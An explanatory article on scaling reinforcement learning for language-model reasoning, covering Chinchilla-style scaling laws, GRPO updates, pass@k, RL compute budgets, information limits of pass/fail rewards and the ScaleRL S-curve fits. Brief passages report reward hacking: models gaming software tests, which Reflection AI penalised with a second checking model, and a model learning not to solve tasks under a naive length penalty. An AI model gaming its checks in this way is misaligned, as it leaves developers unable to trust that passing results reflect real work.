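# Scaling reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning: what is known about its returns and what it teaches

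## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and the result is the base model. Mid-training continues this process on selected data, which often includes worked reasoning. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

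The scores used in RL once came mostly from human preferences. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (March 2022) with RL, using scores from a second model that had learned from people's comparisons of answers, as Nathan Lambert recounts in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 depend on RL with verifiable rewards, where a checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs a program's tests. This kind of training has grown from a small final step into one of the largest uses of computing power in AI.

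A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Pretraining has had usable scaling laws since 2020, but reinforcement learning has only partial ones.

### Pretraining loss and its power law

Pretraining has one number to track, the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but no model reaches zero because real text is partly unpredictable.

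In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of data and the amount of compute, over many orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the input shrinks the loss by the same proportion, so returns diminish predictably. Kaplan's team also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers followed this advice, and many of the large models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

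Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and reached a different conclusion. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, an estimate of how unpredictable the text is. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the number of training tokens is finite. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

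The formula can be used to choose N and D for a fixed compute budget. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, with two per parameter per token to compute a prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change, so more parameters mean fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Replacing D with the budget divided by 6N and differentiating with respect to N shows that the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best N and the best D grow at nearly the same rate, and the ratio between them barely changes with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore advised making both the model and the text about 3.2 times larger for a tenfold increase in budget.

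DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With those figures, the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 for model size and 0.25 for data, and one per cent more text would have helped about four times as much as one per cent more parameters. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which means the typical probability given to the right token rises from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

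Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they used one learning-rate schedule for all their runs and read off losses partway through. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it should shrink towards the end of training. A run that stops before its learning rate has come down has a higher loss than a run planned for that length, so short training looked less effective than it was. Most of their models were also very small. Fitting a curve to partial RL runs could lead to a similar error.

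The later formula also has limits. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split by several methods. For a model of one trillion parameters, one method recommends 26.5 trillion tokens and another 94.1 trillion, although their exponents differ only slightly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a harder test, which fits the formula to low-compute runs and then predicts runs with up to fifty times the compute. The errors grew as the gap widened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, only minimises training loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects many users will train a smaller model for much longer, because it costs less to run.

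Developers still use such laws to plan training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account. Beam is a sparse model that uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Before training it, the company trained a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve of loss against compute. It then judged every proposed change to the recipe by estimating how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. It treated differences under 5% as noise and found models with fewer than half a billion active parameters not very informative. The full-size model matched its predicted performance. Reflection kept the 2022 method of using small runs to settle a large run's design, but it did not follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It trained Beam on 23.8 trillion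 tokens, about a thousand per active parameter.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL, by contrast, the model might be given a mathematics problem with a known answer and write sixteen complete attempts at it. Each attempt, including its written reasoning, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

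If four of the sixteen rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives every correct rollout an advantage of +0.75 and every wrong one −0.25. This subtraction is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues described in 2024 and many later recipes modify. The group's mean serves as an estimate of how hard the problem currently is for the model, so a correct answer earns a large advantage on a problem the model usually fails and almost none on an easy one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which turns the two advantages into about +1.73 and −0.58.

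The update then changes the parameters so that the tokens of the correct rollouts become somewhat more probable in their contexts, and the tokens of the wrong ones less. A brake limits the change. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write the contribution of each token as

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout, and "clip" holds ρ within a band around 1. Once a token in a correct rollout has become more probable by the width of the band, pushing it further earns nothing. In their basic setup one batch holds 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, 768 attempts in all. Then the model, slightly changed, writes new rollouts.

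The signal is crude because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a failed approach, the tokens in that approach get credit too. If all sixteen attempts at a problem succeed, or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Choosing problems is therefore a large part of the work. Reflection AI started with several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly one million, discarding those that were faulty, too easy or too hard for the model.

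At that scale, training also departs somewhat from the simple loop. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% ran for more than an hour, and a system that waited for the slowest would leave most of its chips idle. Reflection therefore ran generation and updating at the same time, so the average token in an update came from a model five versions old. The rewards were also more complicated than 1 or 0. A second model inspected software solutions that had passed their tests, and any that it judged to have gamed the tests lost their credit for correctness. Reflection also penalized long answers. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's technology chief, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive length penalty "will just learn to not solve the task" (*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026).

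### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most results on RL for reasoning come as one of two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over several attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a given problem each time, and the attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

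If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, its pass@16 is about 15%, and its pass@256 is about 92% (1 − 0.99^256). The pass@16 is also the chance that a training group of sixteen rollouts contains at least one correct one, so about six in seven groups would be wasted on this problem.

Now suppose that RL raises the model's chance of solving this problem on each attempt from 1% to 50%. Pass@1 rises fiftyfold, while pass@256 rises from 92% to almost 100%, a change that could be too small to detect in a noisy benchmark. The improvement is large for someone who wants an answer on the first try, but the model could already solve the problem before RL if given enough attempts. Researchers use pass@k at large k to measure coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve within a given number of attempts. Coverage depends on that number. A problem that the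 model solves once in ten thousand tries has a pass@256 of only 2.5%, so in most tests it will be indistinguishable from a problem that the model can never solve.

In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that happen to contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three of them miss the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 44%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. Benchmarks report the mean of these estimates over all their problems.

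Averaged in this way, pass@k often climbs slowly for a long time, because each multiplication of k lets the model solve some harder problems. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k is log-linear in k, meaning that it rises by about the same amount each time k grows by the same factor. This gain comes from test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers. RL compute is used earlier, to generate rollouts and update the model. The two are easy to confuse because RL also tends to change how long a model reasons before it answers.

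### How large the reinforcement learning stage has become

In January 2025, RL still used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to RL, used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) in its RL stage, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, and describe a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Without a published starting point, these increases don't show RL's share of total compute. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came only from later training stages. That would make OpenAI's sequence of models the closest thing to a public experiment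 on RL compute, but it is an outside claim about a company's private work.

By December 2026 the proportions had turned over. "On balance RL now uses more compute than pre-training," Lambert writes, and he compares three models for which enough figures are public:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
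| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

R1's share is higher than R1-Zero's because its row covers the full model. Reflection AI's own report supports the Beam row. Pretraining used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for just under four weeks, and the main RL run used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and produced over 100 million rollouts. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, has the most striking ratio but the weakest evidence. Thinking Machines did not publish how many chips it used for pretraining, and the ratio is high mainly because pretraining lasted under three days. Inkling's RL stage used about a sixteenth as many hours as Beam's.

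RL's share of GPU-hours is also larger than its share of the operations performed, as Lambert notes. Much of the RL stage is spent generating rollouts, and generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one. The hours may matter more for a budget, since a busy chip costs the same whatever it is doing. A SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces shows what looks like the same trend across whole companies. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute, while RL and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates.

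Companies are evidently spending on RL as if its returns were dependable. Reflection saw "no sign of a plateau" in Beam's scores as RL compute grew, and industry leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, report regular returns to RL. But no public scaling law for RL is as well tested as the one that led DeepMind to build a smaller model in 2022.

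## Why reinforcement learning resists a simple scaling law

The method behind Chinchilla relied on four features of pretraining: a single number to predict that changed smoothly, more fresh text than any run could use up, a recipe that behaved much the same at every size, and a unit of compute that everyone counted the same way. RL for language models lacks each of these to some degree. According to Lambert's *How to scale RL* (2025), an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, a team can use a pretraining law to choose the configuration of a large run in advance, while RL curves so far mainly help it decide which algorithm to run for longer.

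### Accuracy has a top

Pretraining loss averages many small predictions across many kinds of text, so it falls smoothly. RL researchers usually track accuracy on a set of problems, which can't pass 100% and often levels off well below that. Khatri and colleagues fitted a pretraining-style power law to the first half of their longest run, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The fit predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the run was levelling off near 65%. When they began the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted ceiling dropped to 74%. An S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% from either starting point.

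Most runs stop too early to show which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a log-linear one. Both fit the observed part of the runs almost perfectly, although the S-curve levels off and the log-linear curve would eventually pass 100%. Predictions were accurate up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. By comparison, researchers have stress-tested pretraining formulas on fiftyfold jumps.

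The choice of test problems also shapes the curve. Suppose a stretch of training doubles the model's odds of solving every problem. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 67% on one test, from 5% to 9.5% on a harder one, and from 95% to 97.4% on an easier one. Depending on which test they saw, someone could conclude that RL was working well, barely working or nearly finished.

### The data change, and then they run out

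In pretraining, researchers can train a small and a large model on identical tokens and attribute the difference in loss to size. In RL, each model trains on rollouts it generates itself, so two models given the same problems train on different data from the first step. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, suggest that this feedback between model and data may give RL different scaling laws from pretraining.

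The value of a problem also changes during training, because the model learns from it only while some of its attempts succeed and others fail. The value of one more rollout therefore varies much more than the value of one more token of text.

Checkable problems are also scarce. Khatri's team used a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them for testing. At 48 problems per step, one pass through the rest (an epoch) takes about 1,100 steps, or 1,500 GPU-hours. Adding compute in their study meant repeating the same problems, and a run of 16,000 GPU-hours went through them roughly ten times. Even Reflection, which had nearly a million tasks for Beam, made more than a hundred attempts per task on average.

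*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a smaller run that trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks mathematically that code meets its specification. The run went through its problems about 13 times, with eight attempts per problem each time, and made nearly 200,000 calls to the verifier, which implies only about 1,900 problems. Late in training, the model showed signs of overfitting, which means improving on the practice problems without improving as much on new ones.

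The Chinchilla formula represents data with a single quantity, D, and treats every token as new. A formula for RL would have to separate the number of distinct problems from the number of attempts at each, and account for how quickly repetition loses its value. It would also need a measure of problem difficulty. Lambert reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained only to imitate worked solutions can already solve most problems in sets like the one Khatri's team used, so stronger models may soon need harder problems.

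### Runs that collapse

Under a power law, more training keeps helping, but RL runs can get worse. The basic recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable around 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its rollouts were hitting the length limit. A curve fitted to the first 3,000 hours would not have predicted this. Changes to the recipe affected both the fitted performance ceiling and the speed of learning, so a result for one recipe may not hold for another.

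Small technical differences can make a training run fail. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points to rollouts from a slightly outdated version of the model and to tiny numerical mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model. If the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities, ρ, the probability ratio used in each update, moves away from 1 even though the model hasn't changed. Older game-playing agents, by contrast, could learn from stored games of almost any age.

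A published RL curve therefore describes a model together with its software, settings and problem set. Pretraining recipes matter too, as Kaplan's learning-rate mistake showed, but developers have converged on recipes that scale predictably.

### Steps, hours and operations

RL papers measure compute in training steps, GPU-hours or floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications), and there is no fixed conversion between these units. A step may contain hundreds or thousands of rollouts, and rollouts often get longer as training goes on, so the thousandth step can take several times as much compute as the first. GPU-hours depend on the chip and on how fully the software uses it.

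Generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory for each one, so it spends much of its time moving data. In pretraining, the chip can process all the tokens of a text together. Khatri's smaller runs used 64 of their 80 GPUs only to generate rollouts.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually uses. They assume 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL, although their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10. To get GPU-hours, they divide the number of operations by the chip's peak speed, the utilisation and the 3,600 seconds in an hour. For 10^24 operations on the chip they use, an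 Nvidia H800 with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the results are:

| Stage and assumed utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 0.15–0.35 | 0.8–1.9 million | $1.6–3.7 million |
| RL, 0.05–0.20 | 1.4–5.6 million | $2.8–11 million |
| RL, appendix range of 0.01–0.10 | 2.8–28 million | $5.6–56 million |

The same amount of arithmetic could thus take twenty times as many GPU-hours in one RL run as in another. Utilisation can also change within a run as rollouts lengthen, which gives the run's curve a different shape when plotted against GPU-hours than against FLOPs. If utilisation stayed constant, changing units would only rescale the horizontal axis.

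### Private curves and expensive sweeps

AI companies probably know much more about these curves than they publish. Lambert calls the set of tricks that works for a particular model and dataset "a well kept secret", and companies rarely release their task sets or the results of failed runs. They also have many unpublished experiments to learn from. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

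Universities can't easily fill the gap. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to find their formula, and a comparable RL study would have to vary the base model, problem set, recipe and length of run together. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on one size of model. That would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million even at the prices Denain and Wu assume for the H800, an older chip than Khatri's team used. Lambert says academics have also lacked stable software for long RL runs, though he expected that to improve sooner than their access to compute.

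### How little a pass or a fail conveys

Another explanation for RL's difficulties starts from the reward itself. A result of pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model's chance of success is p, the average information in one result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the model's chance of success p is 0.5, a pass-or-fail result provides 1 bit of information. When p is 0.01, a failure provides about 0.014 bits and a success provides 6.6, but 99 results out of 100 are failures, so the average is 0.08 bits. By comparison, a text that shows the correct answer to a model that gave it a 1% chance provides all 6.6 bits at once.

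The pass rate also determines how often a group of sixteen independent rollouts has the mixed results that GRPO needs.

| Pass rate | Information per rollout | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 50% | 1 bit | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 15% |

In a batch of 48 problems with a 1% pass rate, only about seven groups of rollouts would change the model, and those changes would be noisy. When a single rollout in sixteen succeeds, it gets an advantage of +0.94 and each failure gets −0.06, so one lucky attempt dominates what the model learns from that problem.

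In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens. Overall, he estimates that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pretraining does.

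Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, added that the pass rate matters as well as the rollout length, and that pretraining must first raise the pass rate to a useful level. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a rollout provides less than 0.0002 bits of information on average, and the pass rate must rise a thousandfold to reach 1%. RL can't easily produce that increase because it has almost no successes to reinforce.

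Those calculations are hard to reconcile with how fast RL works in practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that models can improve strongly in as few as ten steps. With Khatri's batches of 768 rollouts, ten steps supply at most 7,680 bits, less than a kilobyte. The essay's explanation is that pretraining supplies many bits about predicting text, most of them irrelevant to any particular task, while every bit of an RL reward concerns success at the task, provided the model can't game the checker. A small correction is enough if the base model is already close to the right behaviour. This also explains why RL on a language model can't start from scratch, as Patel also argues.

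The essay is openly speculative and reports no experiments, but it makes a useful comparison between RL and training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts. Imitation gives the model a signal on every token, so it should easily beat RL if bits per token were what mattered. The essay says it works less well in practice.

Ord had anticipated part of this reply. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord concedes that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth much less than knowing whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can also give partial credit, which raises the limit above one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Ord's best guess is that RL's low information makes its gains narrow, with large improvements on the tasks that companies train on and fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere.

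Even if Ord's figures are right, they don't by themselves imply that RL scales badly. If, throughout training, every useful bit takes 10,000 times more compute in RL than in pretraining, the whole curve shifts to the right on a logarithmic axis but keeps its slope. Returns diminish faster only if the compute needed per bit rises during training, and longer rollouts can make it rise. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and the second used about 23,000. If rollouts grew in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow with the square of the number of steps, and a hundred times more compute would allow only ten times more steps.

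### Games that follow scaling laws

RL follows scaling laws in some settings. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned through AlphaZero, which combines self-play with a search through possible moves. Jones varied network size, training length and board size, from 3×3 to 9×9. He measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning.

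For the best network at each compute budget, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo, enough to win roughly 95% of games against the weaker network. This slope was the same on every board, but it held only between random play and perfect play, and the curve was flat at both ends. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and Jones could use results from small boards to predict performance on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports similar laws in Connect Four and Pentago.

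Single-player games have no opponents from which to calculate such a rating, and their scores can rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent must learn to aim and dodge to reach 5 or 10 points but needs little extra skill to reach 15 or 20. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces the score with a measure called intrinsic performance, the least compute that a model of any size in the same family needs to reach that score. If the most efficient model needs 10^15 operations to average 15 points, then any agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15.

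They tested this on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. They varied the size of the model and the number of interactions with the game, and found that intrinsic performance I followed

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (X₀/X)^b

Here N is the number of parameters, X is the number of interactions, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each game. As in the Chinchilla formula, one term is the penalty for a small model and the other for too little experience. The best model size again grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.5 for language models. The amount of training needed varied far more between tasks. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on the easiest version of the digit task.

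The digit task also suggests that delayed rewards shift the curve more than they flatten it, at least in a toy setting. Hilton and colleagues varied how many earlier actions shared the credit for each reward, from 1 to 256. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with that number, but the exponent, which determines how quickly returns diminish, hardly changed.

Intrinsic performance grows smoothly with compute by definition, so it can help choose a model's size but can't predict what score a larger budget will reach. The team took measurements partway through single runs, much as Kaplan's team had, and warned against relying on the exact exponents.

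One of their games, CoinRun, did have a natural measure, because the agent either gets the coin or doesn't. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law in compute. On the easy setting, each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio to about 40% of its previous value. Expressed as a success rate, this power law is the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues use, with its bottom at zero and its ceiling at 100%. So a pass/fail reward does not by itself prevent a smooth scaling law.

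In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to predict performance as well as model size. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with many separate achievements. To give single-player agents an Elo rating, they compared two agents' scores on the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. They fitted a line to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations. When they trained with ten times more compute, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points. At a hundred times more, the line overestimated performance by about 80 Elo, or 11 points in win rate. Average score was much harder to predict, and in Craftax a straight line didn't fit it even within the original range.

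These researchers had advantages that language-model developers lack. A game can generate unlimited new positions or levels, so nobody has to reuse a small set of problems. Agents start from random parameters, so earlier training doesn't affect the results. In AlphaZero, the search also provides better moves at every turn, and an evenly matched opponent keeps the win rate near 50%, where each result is most informative. The experiments also take little compute. Jones's training runs took about 500 GPU-hours in total, on gaming cards, and Zheng and colleagues could test 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate for each of four models at seven budgets.

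Even so, Craftax was an exception. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, fell behind at three times that budget, and led again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the game's rewards caused this. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward and largely stopped fighting. In their view, agents didn't need extra capacity because they were replacing one skill with another, and the smaller model could play more of the game for the same compute. They conclude that a single scaling law may not apply to every RL environment.

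## Curves of accuracy against reinforcement learning compute

The best-tested curve for language models is the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues published in October 2025. It relates accuracy R to RL compute C, for one starting model and one set of training problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the accuracy before RL and A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add. The rest of the formula gives the share of that gain the model has made after using compute C. Cmid is the compute at which the share reaches one half, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises around that point. Cmid and B describe compute efficiency, so they affect how soon a run nears its ceiling but not the ceiling itself.

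Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 61%.

| RL compute | Share of gain, B = 2 | Accuracy, B = 2 | Accuracy, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of Cmid | 6% | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| half of Cmid | 20% | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Cmid | 50% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 2 × Cmid | 80% | 52.8% | 47.3% |
| 4 × Cmid | 94% | 58.6% | 52.8% |
| 10 × Cmid | 99% | 60.6% | 57.3% |

Going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes four times the compute when B = 2 and sixteen times when B = 1. Far above Cmid, the curve approaches a power law, and each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap by about 2^B.

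If q is the share of the gain, the formula reduces to q/(1 − q) = (C/Cmid)^B, so the log-odds of q rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Elo ratings are also a log-odds scale, so the straight Elo lines that Zheng and colleagues found in video games are S-curves in win rate against a fixed opponent, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Jones's gain of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute in Hex corresponds to B = 1.25. For language models, the ceiling is unknown, and most of the difficulty comes from estimating it.

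### Fitting half a run and predicting the rest

Khatri's team mainly wanted to compare recipes without running each one to its limit. A recipe that leads early can fall behind later. For example, suppose two recipes both start at 20% with B = 2. One has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its total gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 61% but needs 2,000. The first recipe leads until about 2,700 GPU-hours, so a developer who stopped at 2,000 would pick the one with the lower ceiling.

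Most of the study's runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate worked solutions. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out mathematics problems 16 times. The team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, in which accuracy rises almost linearly, and fitted the curve to the remaining measurements. They paired every ceiling from 45% to 80%, in steps of half a percentage point, with each of 100 values of Cmid. They then found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

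Most of the longer runs lasted 16,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 8,000 and checked its predictions against the rest. The largest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first 50,000 gave a ceiling of 64.5%, with B = 1.70 and Cmid at about 10,900 GPU-hours, and the later measurements stayed close to the predicted curve. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters and is a sparse (mixture-of-experts) model like Beam. They fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted accuracy up to 45,000, and the measurements again matched closely. Scout's fitted ceiling was 71%.

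Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points in either direction, so the team treats ±2 points as the margin of error.

The 100,000-hour forecast was easier to get right than its length suggests. With those fitted values, the model had made 93% of its gain by the halfway mark, and the curve predicted 98% at the end. That leaves at most three points for the second 50,000 GPU-hours, whatever the starting accuracy. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, continued from the curve's slope at the halfway mark, would have missed the curve by less than two points. The run is strong evidence that a good recipe can stay stable for that long, which the basic recipe could not, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve. Scout's forecast was a harder test because it covered nearly three times the compute and up to six points of remaining gain.

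### What moves the ceiling

The team began with a basic recipe close to GRPO and changed one part at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It tested the stable changes in longer runs. Two of these changes raised the fitted ceiling substantially.

The ceiling depended on the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates. The basic recipe used the loss from an earlier recipe called DAPO, which stops a token from contributing once ρ has moved past a cutoff. A loss called CISPO limits the weight that ρ can give a token but lets every token keep contributing. Another, GSPO, computes a single ratio for the whole answer. Both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. Loosening the cutoff in DAPO's loss raised its ceiling up to a point and then lowered it.

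The other was numerical precision. The numerical mismatches that distort ρ are especially large in the network's last layer, which produces logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities. Computing the logits in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), both when generating rollouts and when updating the model, raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

These tests led to ScaleRL, a recipe that combines existing methods. Besides CISPO and FP32 logits, it uses PipelineRL, a system in which the generating chips receive each new version of the model immediately and use it to continue unfinished rollouts. ScaleRL also interrupts reasoning that goes on too long and prompts the model for an answer. It leaves out groups of rollouts with identical rewards and permanently drops any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time.

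The team then ran leave-one-out tests, in which they changed one component of the finished recipe back to its original form and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The results look quite different from those of the first tests:

| Component | Added to an earlier recipe | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | much higher ceiling | similar ceiling, but B falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
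| FP32 logits | ceiling rises from 52% to 61% | little change on the 8-billion-parameter model |
| PipelineRL | much faster, slightly higher ceiling | ceiling within the margin of error |
| Leaving out groups with identical rewards | higher ceiling | ceiling within the margin of error |
| Giving each problem equal weight in the loss | highest ceiling of three options | ceiling within the margin of error |
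| Scaling advantages across the whole batch | about the same | ceiling within the margin of error |

So the nine-point gain from more precise arithmetic nearly disappears once the rest of the recipe is sound. Khatri and colleagues explain that FP32 gives large gains with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's because it reduces their numerical instability. CISPO was also much less sensitive to its settings. Removing FP32 still made results worse on Scout, and the team kept components that looked redundant in case they mattered for other models.

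The first tests may partly have measured how fragile the basic recipe was. They were also short. A 4,000-hour run yields about 17 measurements after the first 1,500 hours, and even ScaleRL has made only about 70% of its gain by the end of such a run. The ±2-point margin comes from repeated runs of the finished recipe, so it may be too small for unstable recipes.

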